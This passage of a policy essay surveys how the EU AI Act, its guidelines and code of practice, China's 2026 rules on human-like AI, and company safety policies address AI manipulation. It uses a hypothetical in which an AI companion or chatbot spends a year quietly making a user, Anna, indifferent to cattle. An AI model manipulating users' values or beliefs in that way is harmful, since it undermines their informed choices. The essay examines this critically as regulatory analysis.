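The European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulative systems. Article 5(1)(a), which Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes in part, applies to "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, someone significant harm.

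Under *Recital 29* of the Act's preamble, a company can violate the ban without intending harm, and a technique can count as manipulation even if people know about it but cannot resist it. Ordinary advertising that complies with other laws does not in itself count as harmful manipulation.

In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) criticised a draft of the ban for protecting behaviour but not preferences. They pointed out that a system could change what someone wants today and affect her behaviour only much later, so people applying the law might never connect the two. They proposed also prohibiting the purposeful distortion of preferences, but the final wording still refers to behaviour.

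The European Commission's guidelines on the ban partly address this criticism. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, they extend "subliminal techniques" to include those that influence how people form values and opinions, a criterion the organisation considers highly subjective. But the ban's other conditions still apply, including harm, which the guidelines divide into physical, psychological, and financial or economic harm. If the cooking app weakens Anna's concern for cattle, it may not harm her in any of these ways. Cattle may suffer as a result, but their suffering would not count because the ban covers harm to persons.

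The guidelines also exempt "lawful persuasion", which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) summarises as appealing to reason and emotions while explaining the system's objectives and functioning. If the association's chatbot stated its purpose, it could probably give Anna true but one-sided arguments for a year without breaking this rule.

A separate code of practice covers developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines harmful manipulation as a risk from "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that developers must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. If developers find a risk unacceptable, they must reduce it and assess it again. In most cases they must also let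 qualified outsiders test their models.

Unlike Article 5, the code's definition mentions beliefs, but it does not mention values or preferences. The definition is also hard to apply. In its *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025), the European Partnership for Democracy complains that the language on manipulation "lacks actionable clarity" and asks for the code to name concrete threats, such as personalised messages that discourage people from voting. At a meeting described in CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, the code's signatories were still discussing how to identify manipulation scenarios.

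### China's rules on human-like AI

In April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued rules for AI services that simulate a human personality in sustained emotional interaction with users. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports that the rules prohibit emotional manipulation that leads users to make irrational decisions, and content that induces emotional dependency.

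Under China's rules on humanlike AI services, providers may not aim to control users' psychology, replace their social lives or make them dependent, according to *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), from the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社. The services also may not generate content that panders excessively to users, which amounts to a rule against one kind of sycophancy. Providers must show a pop-up if a user seems to be becoming dependent, and Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) adds that users must get a reminder after more than two hours of continuous use. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* notes that Article 19 requires a convenient way to leave.

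Exits and reminders help people notice that they are relying on a machine, without locking in anyone's values. But a reminder about time would not help Anna notice that her companion had spent a year making her indifferent to cattle. The rules also exclude work assistants, educational tools and other services without sustained emotional interaction, so they may not cover an AI tutor that shapes a child's values through lessons. Because the rules regulate providers, they offer little protection against a government that wants to shape its citizens' values itself.

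### What is enforced and what is only promised

The EU's ban is binding law that took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable six months later. About a year after it took effect, however, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action under Article 5. The guidelines that mention values are not binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*. An amending regulation passed in 2026 gives the EU's AI Office new enforcement powers, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

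The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but the code of practice is voluntary, and only its signatories have committed to its detailed procedures.

China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Xinhua reported that day that the AI platforms Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao had recently announced they were suspending their AI agent features. The timing suggests that the rules affected what companies offered, but the suspensions do not show whether the remaining services manipulate anyone.

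AI companies' policies are promises, and they differ in what they cover. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and colleagues ask Anthropic's models not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework, leaving the problem to its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities covered by its Frontier Safety Framework. Its concern was models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

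A company can revise such policies without asking its users, so it can correct mistakes but also drop a safeguard that has become expensive. Outsiders could check the promises more easily if companies published what they reward their models for and let independent researchers follow consenting users over several years. That would also help Anna discover a change in her values and decide for herself whether to reverse it.
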